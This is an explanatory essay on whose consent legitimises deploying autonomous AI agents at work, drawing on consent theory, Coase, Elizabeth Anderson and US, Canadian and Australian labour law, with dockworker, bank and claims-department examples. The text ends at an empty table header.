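# Whose consent legitimises deploying autonomous AI agents in workplaces

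## What does it mean to consent to an AI agent at work?

Employers have begun to give work to AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a task by taking actions themselves, such as sending messages, running code or moving machines, with little step-by-step human direction. This changes the jobs of their staff and sometimes affects people who have no connection with the firm. Employers, unions and governments disagree about whose agreement is needed before agents are deployed. Some hold that a fair bargain between employer and workers is enough, because a workplace is the business of the people in it. Others want the public, or a regulator acting for it, to have a say as well.

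In July 2026 the Maritime Union of Australia, which represents dockworkers, ran advertisements accusing the ports operator DP World of planning to replace them with AI and automation "without public consent, without proper rules, and without government oversight", according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*. The wording is odd for a union, which would usually complain that the employer had not asked its members. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) makes that complaint in a statement supporting the union against DP World, calling for no automation "without the full agreement of the workforce". The Australian union also asks for more bargaining rights, but Sexton (2026) reported in *AI demands a social dividend, wharfies say* that it told the trade press "This isn't just about wharfies", meaning dockworkers.

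A union that expects to lose up to a thousand jobs has an obvious reason to seek public support, and the phrase may just be good campaigning. It is still unclear what would count as consent to such a system and who could give it.

### How an agent differs from an automated machine

The law has no settled definition of an AI agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises this and cites Singapore's working description, "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives". Computer scientists have offered many others. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024. They found that all seven included autonomy, meaning that an agent can plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal without step-by-step guidance.

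By contrast, engineers decide in advance what an automated container crane lifts, where it travels and when it stops. A dockworker who watches it for a week has a fair idea of what it will do the following week.

A worker learns less about what to expect from a week of watching an AI agent than from a week of watching a crane. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents in which a language model determines, during the task, which actions to take, how many, and in what order. A financial analyst's agent might query a database, fetch market data from an outside service, run a calculation and email the result. It may take different steps if given the same task the next day. Earlier steps also affect later ones, so information retrieved at the start can end up in an email at the end. A worker who agrees to an agent therefore agrees to a range of possible conduct, whereas a crane's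 work is close to a routine.

The employer largely decides how wide that range is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for the tools and permissions an agent has and the systems it can interact with. An agent that can only read the staff rota can do far less than the same agent with access to payroll and outside email. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a highly capable agent stop for approval at every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised all night.

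Agents also change after deployment. Crane software gets updates too, but the crane usually keeps doing the same job. When a supplier replaces the language model inside an agent, or a manager connects another tool, the agent's behaviour can change in every task it performs, with no visible sign in the office. An agreement that workers gave in March may therefore not describe the agent they work with in September.

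There is no sharp line between AI agents and other software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree, and their scale can include both a self-driving car and a chatbot with tools. DP World's automated trucks and the software it is reportedly testing to schedule dockers' shifts might fall at several points on this scale, depending on how much each system decides on its own.

### Four conditions of valid consent

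Consent is informed, voluntary agreement by someone entitled to give it, and it makes permissible what would otherwise wrong that person. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) describes its effect as releasing others from duties they would otherwise owe the person who consents. The release covers only the act agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which deals mainly with medicine, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". Valid consent to an AI agent at work therefore requires information, real freedom to refuse, entitlement to decide and a defined scope, and any one of these can be missing while the other three are present.

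Consent requires information, though philosophers dispute how much. If an insurance office tells its claims handlers that a new agent will draft replies to customers, and they agree, they have consented only to a drafting aid. They have not consented to the agent sending the replies and closing the claims if management gave it permission to do so without telling them. This is true even on the undemanding view in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, which requires only that people understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other side is asking them to permit.

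Informed consent to an AI agent may be possible even though no employer can list in advance everything the agent might do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients can validly consent to a treatment with unknown side effects, so long as the side effects are unknown purely because the research is at an early stage. By the same reasoning, an employer may still obtain informed consent if it admits that it cannot predict some of the agent's behaviour, but not if it conceals the agent's permissions.

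How freely workers can refuse depends on what happens to them if they do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives two examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). In the first, an employer asks staff to agree to camera monitoring. The Board thinks it unlikely that they could answer without feeling pressure, because they depend on the employer for their living. In the second, an employer wants to let a film crew work in part of an office, and offers anyone who objects an equivalent desk elsewhere, with no penalty. The Board accepts this consent as free. Most AI agents seem closer to the camera case. When an agent allocates a whole team's work, the employer cannot offer anyone who objects an equivalent role outside the agent's reach, and one member cannot opt out while the others carry on. This is a large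 part of why consent at work so often has to be collective.

Entitlement, or having the right to give the consent in question, is easier to overlook because everyone who was asked may be happy. Suppose a sales team votes for an agent that will run its weekly meeting by imitating its manager's voice and manner, which it learned from the manager's recordings and messages. The manager has not agreed. The vote may be free and well informed, but the team had no right to consent to the use of someone else's likeness. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, ran workshops on such "manager clone agents" with 23 managers and workers, and they point to the unauthorised use of people's digital likenesses as a pressing problem. The same problem arises, less obviously, when staff agree to let an agent read a mailbox full of customers' letters.

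Workers' consent to an AI agent doesn't cover uses beyond those they agreed to. For example, warehouse staff might accept an agent that assigns shifts, and six months later a manager might connect it to the performance records, so that it starts recommending dismissals. Even if the staff were told the truth about the original system and were free to refuse it, they never agreed to this one. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 15 people about an imaginary app that tracks employees' wellbeing. One participant described consent to most services as a "front door" that people pass through once, with no clear way afterwards to revise what they agreed to. Even a written agreement may leave its scope open to argument. In *DP World (Fremantle) Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union*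 (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), the parties disputed whether moving crane drivers from their cabins to a remote desk, where they would still steer by joystick, was "automation" within the meaning of their agreement.

Whether people can withdraw their consent depends on the field. Patients usually can, and so can people who have agreed to the use of their personal data under European law, but someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot. Collective agreements are closer to the car sale, since they normally bind both sides for a fixed term. For example, the Maritime Union cannot lawfully strike until its present contract with DP World expires in 2028. The longer workers are bound, the more it matters that the agreement specifies which system they accepted, with which permissions, and what happens when either changes.

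### From notice to co-determination

Industrial relations researchers often picture workers' influence over decisions as a ladder or an escalator. *Mapping employee involvement and participation in institutional context* (2022) traces the escalator to a government-funded project of the late 1980s and early 1990s associated with the British scholar Mick Marchington. BroadVoice (2024), a research project on worker participation, ranks the forms by intensity, from information, consultation and joint examination of a proposal up to co-determination. Collective bargaining, in which an employer and a union negotiate terms that bind the whole group the union represents, belongs between consultation and co-determination.

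| Rung | What the employer must do | Is it consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell workers or their representatives about the deployment | No |
| Consultation | Inform them and hear their views before deciding | No |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiate with the union | Only if the talks end in an agreement that covers the deployment |
| Co-determination | Wait for the representatives' agreement, or for a ruling in its place | Yes, if the representatives agree; a ruling is a substitute for consent |

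Most of these rungs have real examples. Spain's Riders Law of 2021, one of several examples in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), entitles workers' representatives to notice of the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds consultation for people who work through digital platforms. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America bargained for a term that bars companies from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and compensation safeguards for digital replicas of performers, which shows that a collective agreement can protect individual consent as well as stand in for it.

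Consultation is the rung that people most easily mistake for consent, because it can be very thorough when done well. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a credible process. Before adoption, the employer would disclose the system's purpose and data sources and assess its effects on safety, privacy and equality. Workers' representatives would then test the system and take independent technical advice, and after adoption both sides would monitor errors, workload and injuries. This would do much to meet the condition of information. But an employer can complete every step, hear a unanimous objection and deploy the agent anyway. Workers' agreement does not authorise the deployment if their refusal could not have changed the outcome.

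When a union or a works council (a body that a firm's employees elect to represent them) agrees to the use of an AI agent, it does so on behalf of everyone, including those who voted against. The outvoted workers have not personally consented. If the agreement binds them fairly, it is because their representatives had a right to decide for the group, and whether they had that right is a question of legitimacy.

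### Whose agreement might matter

Four groups have some claim to be heard: the employer, its present workers, workers who are absent or not yet hired, and outsiders (in legal terms, "third parties"), meaning anyone else the deployment affects. Their positions can differ widely, for example at a bank. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about the AI systems they used, including bank staff whose underwriting software approved or refused loans. Some of these systems may be too simple to count as AI agents in the sense used above, but the people around them are in the same positions as they would be around an agent.

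The bank chooses the software and decides how much to leave to it. Even the bank's consent may be poorly informed, because a bank that buys a system from a supplier may not know much about how it works. The loan officers answer to customers for decisions they did not make, and Lee and colleagues point out that the person using such a system may not have chosen its level of autonomy. Officers on leave, and recruits who will join next year on terms their predecessors accepted, can have interests that conflict with those of the staff who negotiate. A deal that protects every current job and leaves posts empty as people retire is good for everyone negotiating it but bad for the people who would have filled those posts. The software also affects loan applicants, who may not know that it decided their case.

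Asking each outsider for consent is often impossible. The same is true of much public policy. A change to traffic rules affects how many people die on the roads, but nobody thinks it needs every citizen's consent. In such cases a public body usually decides on people's behalf. Whether some AI agents need this kind of authorisation depends on how far their effects reach beyond the firm, and agents have already affected people outside the organisations that ran them.

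### Wise, lawful, and whose decision

Arguments about workplace AI tend to mix up whether a deployment is wise, whether it is lawful, and who is entitled to decide on it. Legitimacy concerns the last of these. A decision is legitimate when the people entitled to make it have done so in a way that those bound by it have reason to accept. This idea comes from the theory of the state and needs some care when applied to a workplace, because an employee can resign far more easily than a citizen can emigrate.

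The theory does help to separate legitimacy from good results. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), while for Philip Pettit even a just social order is illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way. If a hospital secretly introduced an agent that cut waiting times, its nurses could fairly complain about the secrecy even if every patient were better off. Nurses elsewhere might approve a rota agent after months of open debate and then find that it schedules badly. Acceptance doesn't prove legitimacy either. The sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a matter of what people believe about those in authority, which helps explain why staff comply, but staff who believe that management may do as it likes could be wrong.

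Under European data protection law, consent is only one of six grounds for processing personal data, so an employer may act lawfully without it. An employer that has consent must still meet its other obligations, such as fairness and necessity.

The union's advertisement mixes all of these together. The phrase "without public consent" disputes DP World's right to make the decision. The complaint about missing rules and oversight is about the law, and mostly about what the union thinks the law should be. The jobs at stake matter to whether the plan is wise. Even if DP World complied with every statute and showed that its terminals would run better, it would still have to explain why it had the right to make the decision. It is also possible that nobody asked the public and that DP World did not need to.

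## Why might agreement between employer and workers be enough?

A warehouse that buys faster conveyor belts doesn't ask the town for permission, and few people think that it should. Employers who want to treat AI agents in the same way can draw on old ideas about property and contract, and on economists' work about how people bargain over harm. A strong version of their argument runs as follows:

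1. A firm owns or rents its tools, and owners may normally decide how to use them.
2. Workers join the firm by contract, agree to follow its directions in return for pay, and may leave.
3. The people closest to a risk know most about it.
4. Where some danger remains, higher wages can pay workers for bearing it.
5. Public approval of each deployment would be slow, and the officials giving it would know little about the workplace.
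6. Agreement between the employer and its workers is therefore enough to make a deployment legitimate.

Owning an AI agent explains why an employer can propose using it, but little more. A haulage firm that owns a lorry still needs someone to agree to drive it. Likewise, owning software that reads staff messages gives a firm no right over those staff, so any such right has to come from their agreement.

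The claim that employers and workers know their workplace better than outsiders do is plausible for AI agents. A nurse will notice if a rota agent keeps giving the same three people the night shift, which an official reading the supplier's documents would miss. Most firms buy their software, but they still have to adjust it on site. *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, by Adams-Prassl, Ferreras and colleagues, gives the example of a facial recognition system that matches workers' faces with a certain accuracy. The employer chooses how close a match must be before a door opens, and a regulator could hardly make that choice for every door in the country. Yet the paper also describes algorithms that fire workers and that management "neither control nor understand". People on site may know well how an agent affects their working day but have little idea what it will do next.

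### Bargaining over harm

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic reason for thinking that people can often settle a harm between themselves in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that preventing harm to one party harms the other, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work, and stopping it would spare the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase thought most economists of the time overlooked this second harm when they wanted to make a smoky factory pay for its damage, tax it, or keep it away from houses.

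Ronald Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's unfenced field, where the crop is worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him at least $3 a year more than its other costs. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to keep only two. Keeping the third steer then means giving up that $3, so it costs him the same as under the first rule. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size under either rule, and only the division of money changes.

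The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose an agent that assigns repair jobs would save a firm $50,000 a year but disrupt its engineers' evenings, which they would tolerate for $30,000. If the engineers have the right to refuse, the firm can pay them something between the two figures and both sides gain. If the firm has the right to deploy, the engineers would pay at most $30,000 to stop it, which is less than the firm would save, so the agent is deployed in either case. If the engineers would tolerate the disruption only for $70,000, then in theory the agent would be kept out whoever held the right. In practice, if the firm held it, the engineers might not have the $50,000 needed to stop the deployment.

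This is a good argument for letting the two sides bargain, but it does not show that the employer should hold the right to decide. For the engineers, who holds that right is the important question, since under one rule they receive at least $30,000 and under the other they get the disruption and no money. Coase was asking how to get the most valuable use out of land, cattle and machinery. Who must consent depends on who holds the right initially, and that needs a separate argument.

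Coase also called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Someone has to find the other parties, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. This is fairly easy in workplaces, because the employer and staff already know one another and a union can negotiate for everybody. It is harder with factory smoke, which may reach a vast number of people, and Coase thought that government rules might well improve matters there. He was wary of such rules in other cases because, he wrote, officials face political pressure and no competitors, and general rules inevitably catch some cases that they do not fit.

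His doubts support the claim that public approval would work badly, but they support it less as an agent's effects spread further beyond the workplace. They are also a stronger objection to approving every deployment than to setting general rules. For instance, a government could require a human to review every dismissal without inspecting any particular agent.

Coase's own work raises a further difficulty, because he held that firms exist largely because they do away with bargaining. Buying each task separately on the market would mean constant renegotiation, so a manager gives orders instead. *Little Republics* (González-Ricoy, 2021) quotes an earlier article in which Coase remarks that a workman who changes department does so "because he is ordered to do so". If that is right, most workers bargain, if at all, only when they are hired. When the firm introduces an AI agent three years later,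 it does so by instruction, and it can say only that the workers agreed to take instructions.

### The price of danger

Some dangers remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, and workers may accept them if the pay is good enough. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that unpleasant work tends to pay more, other things being equal. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential, or wage premium, and use it to estimate how much money workers want in return for a slightly higher chance of death. The formula is:

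implied value of a statistical life = extra annual pay ÷ extra annual risk of death

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one pays $480 more a year and carries an added 1 in 25,000 annual risk of death. If 25,000 people take the riskier job, on average one more of them will die each year, and together they will receive an extra $12 million. That sum, which is the extra pay divided by the added risk, is called the value of a "statistical" life because nobody has agreed to die for it.

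The premium gives an employer a reason to reduce danger. If a guard that removes the danger costs $300 a year for each worker, the firm can fit the guard, stop paying the $480 premium and save $180. If the guard costs $900, the firm will pay the premium and leave the danger in place. On this theory the workers have no complaint, because they took the job knowing the risk and thought $480 was enough.

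All of this depends on what the workers know. If they believe the added risk is only 1 in 100,000, they would accept the job for an extra $120 at the same rate of $12 million. The firm would then no longer find the $300 guard worth buying, even though the machine is just as dangerous.

Extra pay for danger also depends on whether workers can move. In a town with one warehouse, the employer may pay nothing extra for danger, and the formula would imply that the workers put no value on their lives. Economists sometimes say that firms can get workers to accept worse conditions by paying higher wages. Cetty argues in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, that this assumes workers have enough bargaining power to make the exchange. Even where they do, real jobs are hard to compare because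 they differ in skill and comfort as well as danger. People who mind danger less are also more likely to take dangerous jobs.

The formula is also hard to apply to AI agents because it needs an estimate of the risk. Roofing and mining have long accident records, but an agent installed last month has none, and the supplier may replace its language model before one builds up. Many of the risks also have nothing to do with death. A claims handler might fear being blamed for an agent's mistakes, or losing her job on its recommendation. She could ask for more money, but neither she nor her employer would have much idea how much was fair.

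### When the argument works

Agreement between employer and workers is enough if they bear all the risk between them, know what it is, and can both refuse. If others bear some of the risk, the two sides can make a deal that suits them both at the expense of someone who never heard of it. Workers who do not know the risk have not consented to it, and will probably accept too little pay for taking it. If workers cannot refuse, the employer does not need to offer them anything.

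Some deployments probably meet all these conditions. An agent that sorts a design studio's own files, with the designers' agreement and no access to anything else, seems to concern only the studio. The bank's underwriting software does not meet them because loan applicants bear much of the risk, even if the loan officers are happy with it. Cases in between are harder to judge, partly because people disagree about how often workers can really refuse, and because the law forbids workers to accept certain dangers at any wage.

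### Anderson's objection to the employment contract

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacks the idea that an employment contract gives an employer this kind of authority. In *Private Government* (2017) she describes an imaginary state in which almost everyone has a superior they must obey. Orders can change without notice, the authorities may read people's email, and nobody elected the rulers. The usual punishment is exile, and most exiles can only go to another state like it. She says most Americans work under such a government.

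She calls this private government, meaning rule by people who can act as they please and need not answer to those they command. It is private because the employer treats its decisions as none of the workers' business. One of her examples, as Cetty reports it, is Penn State University's threat to charge employees an extra $100 a month for health insurance if they did not complete a survey that asked about their sexual and reproductive choices.

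Anderson accepts that workers sign contracts and may resign, but argues that most have no hand in writing the terms. Employment in the United States is usually at will, so an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, apart from a few that the law rules out. Few workers outside unions and senior posts negotiate how much authority their employer will have. Workers can choose between employers, but most offer much the same terms.

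She compares this with coverture, the old legal rule under which a wife lost the right to own property or make contracts in her own name. If the law had kept coverture but allowed free divorce and let couples agree on exceptions before the wedding, a lucky few women would have escaped it, but most would still have had good reason to object. Choosing freely from a set of options does not show that the set was fair. Similarly, if every large warehouse in a region used an AI agent to set the pace of work, a picker could choose which agent to work under but could not choose to work without one.

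Anderson's critics reply that most workers seem content, and that people often freely enter unequal relationships, for example by joining a church. Cetty answers that work is far more central to people's lives than a book club or a church, and that many stay in jobs they dislike because the alternative may be unemployment. Anderson grants that most employers never use their full powers, but thinks workers are still unfree because what they enjoy depends on the employer's restraint. Her description fits some countries better than others, since much of Europe requires a reason for dismissal and some European workers have works councils.

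According to a review of *Private Government* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Elizabeth Anderson regards workplace governance as "a problem of government, not of markets". She proposes easier exit, rules that bind managers, constitutional rights at work and, her preferred remedy, a greater voice for workers through arrangements such as co-determination. Her objection therefore leaves room for workplace consent, provided that it means more than signing a contract when hired.

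### Is a firm like a state?

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing firms. In 2016, Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended this comparison between firms and states against six objections, including ones based on owners' property rights, workers' consent and workers' freedom to leave. If they are right, staff can claim a say over an AI agent that manages them on much the same grounds as citizens claim a say over their laws.

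Some versions of this argument rest on the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone subject to an authority should have a democratic say in its decisions. Loan applicants would gain little from this principle, because a bank's refusal to lend affects them but the bank cannot give them orders. A firm could therefore become fully democratic in this sense and still deploy an agent that harmed its customers.

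The most common reply is that people choose their employer and can leave, whereas most never chose their state. Mayer (2001), in *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy*, argues that residents of a country have a moral right to a vote but employees do not, because employees submitted to authority voluntarily. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had gone further and denied that bosses have any authority. On their view, telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you a can of tuna, since either side can end the arrangement.

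González-Ricoy points out that a boss can remove an employee from the firm, while an employee can only remove herself. A dismissed employee usually loses her only job, whereas a grocer who loses a customer has many others. An employee who leaves may also lose seniority or find that her contract bars her from working for a competitor. Still, he concedes that resigning is generally easier than emigrating.

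His more persuasive argument compares workplaces to towns. People can move between towns fairly easily, but nobody concludes that mayors need not answer to voters. He suggests that free exit may be enough to justify a boxing match because the fight is soon over, but that authority that lasts for years and affects people's basic interests needs other checks as well. This seems right, though a critic might answer that towns also govern people who were born there. The argument also does not settle whether the right check on an employer is a vote, a union or a law against unfair dismissal.

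Mayer denies that workers have a moral right to democracy at work, but he thinks the public may require it if voters are convinced of its benefits. In his view, owners have no moral right that would prevent this. An employer who relies on Mayer to resist a staff vote on an AI agent would therefore have to accept that the electorate could impose one.

The other reply is that owners should make the decisions because they bear the losses. In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) lists a similar view among the usual objections to workplace democracy, that only those who supply the capital should govern a firm. The objection has some force, since staff collect their wages in a bad year while shareholders may get nothing. Dahl, quoted by Mayer, answers that workers normally lose more when a firm declines, because selling shares is much easier than finding another job. Adams-Prassl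 and colleagues likewise call workers "labor investors", who put their time and health into a firm and cannot spread that investment over dozens of others as a shareholder can.

Both sides of this exchange are thinking about a firm that does badly. Workers can also lose their jobs because an AI agent does well, while the owners keep the savings. The Maritime Union fears losing a thousand jobs to automation at DP World, which would happen only if the automation worked.

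## When must an employer bargain with workers before deploying AI?

In the United States, an employer whose workers have no union can deploy an AI agent without discussing it with them. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 obliges a private employer to bargain only with a union that most workers in a group have chosen, and only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union. An employer with a union must bargain over some decisions and may make others alone. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether an employer must bargain over replacing workers with software.

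The Act requires both sides to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but it does not require them to agree. An employer may reject every union demand as long as it is genuinely trying to reach a contract. This gives workers more than consultation, because the employer cannot act until it has negotiated, but it does not give them a veto.

### Which decisions the union can insist on

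In a 1958 case about the manufacturer Borg-Warner, the Supreme Court distinguished terms of employment, which employers must bargain over, from other subjects. The company had refused to sign any contract unless the union agreed to let all the employees vote on the company's last offer before a strike. The Court held that the company could propose this clause but could not refuse to sign a contract without it, because the clause concerned the workers' dealings with their own union and not their terms of employment.

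Lawyers call terms of employment mandatory subjects and most other lawful matters permissive subjects. Either side may insist on a mandatory subject, and a union may strike over it. An employer can decline to discuss a permissive subject and can make changes to it without bargaining.

For some uses of AI, it is fairly clear whether an employer must bargain. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, held that an employer must bargain before hiding surveillance cameras in a workplace. An agent that monitors claims handlers or recommends disciplining them affects working conditions in much the same way. The answer is less clear for an agent that does the handlers' work for them, and two Supreme Court cases support different conclusions.

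In *Fibreboard* (1964), a company told its maintenance workers' union that it was giving their work to a contractor, who would save money by using fewer people and cutting benefits and overtime. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the same work continued in the same plant, the company had invested no capital, and it wanted to save on labour costs, which a union can negotiate about. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but sought to limit it. In his view, decisions such as buying labour-saving machinery "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and employers need not bargain over them.

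In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company stopped serving a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the workers it employed there. The Court held that an employer must bargain over a decision of this type only if the benefit to labour relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. It thought bargaining would have achieved little, since the union had no control over what the nursing home paid. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the test considered only management's interests, not the workers' interest in keeping their jobs. The majority said in a footnote that it took no view on automation.

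In practice, whether an employer must bargain now depends largely on its motive. An employer that only wants to cut labour costs must generally bargain, but one that is changing the direction of its business need not, even if many people lose their jobs. Most firms that adopt AI agents will probably have both motives, and a well-advised employer will emphasise the change of direction.

### Bargaining over effects

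Even where an employer may decide alone, it must bargain over how its decision affects workers, including who loses their job first, severance pay, retraining, and the workload of those who stay. The Court in *First National Maintenance* required this bargaining to happen at a meaningful time, which should mean before the employer sends dismissal letters.

The penalties for failing to bargain over the effects of a decision are much weaker than those for failing to bargain over the decision itself. In *Fibreboard* the Court upheld an order to reopen the maintenance department and reinstate the workers with back pay. If an employer fails only to bargain over effects, the usual remedy is limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks. Two weeks' wages may not deter an employer that expects to save a great deal from an agent.

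### Rights the union has already signed away

Most union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists matters the employer may decide alone. Employers often cite this clause when a union complains that they failed to bargain, and the NLRB has changed its position on how specific the clause must be.

Under the present rule, a union loses its right to bargain over a change only if it has clearly and unmistakably given up that right. The Board returned to this rule in December 2024, when it ruled against Endurance Environmental Solutions, a rubbish-haulage company that had put video cameras in its 400 trucks without bargaining. The company had pointed to a contract clause that allowed it to "implement changes in equipment", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Test* (2024). Under the rule the Board had adopted in 2019, known as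 contract coverage, it would have asked only whether the change fell within the ordinary meaning of the clause. The contract would not have needed to mention the change specifically, as Littler's *NLRB Returns to Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Standard* explains.

The one dissenting member, Marvin Kaplan, thought the 2019 rule showed more respect for bargaining, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *NLRB Restores “Clear and Unmistakable” Standard*. His view has some merit, because a union may have accepted a broad clause in return for higher pay, and the employer can fairly say that it has paid for its freedom. But a union that agreed to "changes in equipment" in 2019 was probably thinking of things like new trucks, and few people would say that it consented to an AI agent by signing those words.

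The 2024 rule may not last. The Board's General Counsel, who acts as its chief prosecutor, wrote in August 2026 that she would urge the Board to return to contract coverage. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, told regional offices to keep applying existing law in the meantime. She also plans to challenge two 2023 decisions that make it harder for employers to justify a change as a continuation of past practice. That defence would be useful to an insurer that replaces its claims software every few years.

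The Board now has a 3-1 Republican majority, but its precedents stand until it changes them, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. The new majority overturned its first precedent in September, a rule on outbursts by workers, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The law firm Taft, in *A New NLRB Majority*, expects the contract coverage standard to return.

Employers may not have to wait for that. The federal appeals court in Washington, which can review any of the Board's rulings, already uses contract coverage, and so do three other federal appeals courts. An employer with a broadly worded clause might therefore lose before the Board and win on appeal.

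### An agent in a claims department

Suppose an insurer employs 40 unionised claims handlers at $60,000 a year each. It plans to cut 20 of those posts and pay a supplier $500,000 a year for an AI agent to do the work. It would save $1.2 million a year in wages, or $700,000 after paying the supplier.

The insurer would probably describe the agent as labour-saving machinery. The union would compare the case to *Fibreboard*, because the insurer would be selling the same policies and settling the same claims at a lower labour cost. The union could add that renting the agent by the year looks more like hiring a contractor than investing in a machine. The union seems to have the better argument, though the insurer could strengthen its own by showing that the agent is part of a move into a new kind of insurance.

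The union might still struggle to show that bargaining would be useful. To match the saving, each of the 40 handlers would have to take a pay cut of $17,500, or about 29%. If the agent cost only $100,000, the cut would be $27,500, or nearly half their pay. In 1991 the Board held that an employer moving work to another site does not have to bargain over the decision if the union could not have offered enough to change it. If the Board took the same approach to AI, workers would be least likely to have a right to bargain over the cheapest agents, which threaten their jobs most.

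A union can offer more than pay cuts. It could propose that the insurer reduce posts only as people leave, which would take four years if five handlers left each year. It could also ask for a rule that a person must approve every refusal of a claim. The insurer might accept either proposal in return for the handlers' help in testing the agent.

A management-rights clause would be the next obstacle. If the union's contract let the insurer "introduce new technology", the contract coverage test would probably allow it to deploy the agent without bargaining. The 2024 rule would instead require the insurer to show that the union had knowingly given up its right to bargain over this kind of change. Whatever the clause said about the decision to deploy the agent, the insurer would probably still have to bargain over the effects.

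If both sides bargained in good faith but could not agree (an impasse), the insurer could lawfully put its last offer into effect and start using the agent without the handlers' agreement. The handlers could strike, but most contracts forbid strikes while they are in force.

### Laws written for technological change

Canada has specific rules for bargaining over new technology during a contract. The Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated industries such as banks, airlines and ports, requires an employer to give the union 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect a significant number of employees. The notice must describe the change and estimate how many people it will affect. The union then has 30 days to ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen the contract. If the board agrees that the change would do substantial harm, the employer must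 wait to make it until the two sides reach a deal or can legally strike or lock out. This gives unions considerable power, since workers in Canada can seldom strike in the middle of a contract.

The Code has gaps. The two sides can opt out of the statutory procedure by agreeing on their own. The definition of technological change also requires the introduction of equipment or material "of a different nature or kind". A bank's first claims agent might well qualify, but a supplier replacing the language model inside it probably would not.

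British Columbia's Labour Relations Code covers any change that affects the terms or security of employment of a significant number of unionised workers, whether or not it involves equipment. The employer must give 60 days' notice and then try in good faith to agree on an adjustment plan with the union, which may cover retraining, severance pay or alternatives to the change. A plan that both sides accept is binding, but the employer can make the change without one.

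These rules protect workers once an employer plans a particular change. Unions in British Columbia also want general terms on AI in their contracts, but report little success. In *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026), Crystal Braunwarth of the BC Federation of Labour says employers have been "just flat out refusing to bargain AI language". The teachers' union told the reporter that employers would not even discuss a committee on AI.

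The faculty union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology asked to add AI to the existing clause on technological change, set up a joint committee, and have a person review any hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, replied that the technology was changing too quickly for contract language to be practical. The union was not persuaded, but it signed without the terms rather than delay a settlement. It would be hard to call this a refusal to bargain, because the law allows an employer to listen to a proposal and reject it.

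Ontario's hospital workers cannot lawfully strike, so an arbitration board settles any terms that the union and the hospitals cannot agree on. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), one such board ruled in August 2026 on a contract for 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals. The union had asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The board rejected this because it thought the contract's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI. The union can use the board's reading of that article the next time a hospital introduces an agent without telling it.

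Australia requires employers to consult workers, but generally only after deciding on a change. Under industry-wide awards and most enterprise agreements, once an employer has made a "definite decision" on a major change, including a change of technology, it must tell the affected workers, discuss ways to reduce the harm, and consider what they say. Workers may not strike before their agreement's expiry date, so DP World's dockworkers must wait until 2028.

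Consultation can still embarrass an employer. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The finance workers' union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and argued that call volumes were rising. The bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It seems to have made a mistake that its call-centre staff could have pointed out. If the bot had worked as the bank hoped, the duty to consult would probably not have saved the jobs.

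| Place | What triggers the duty | What the employer must do | If the two sides do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
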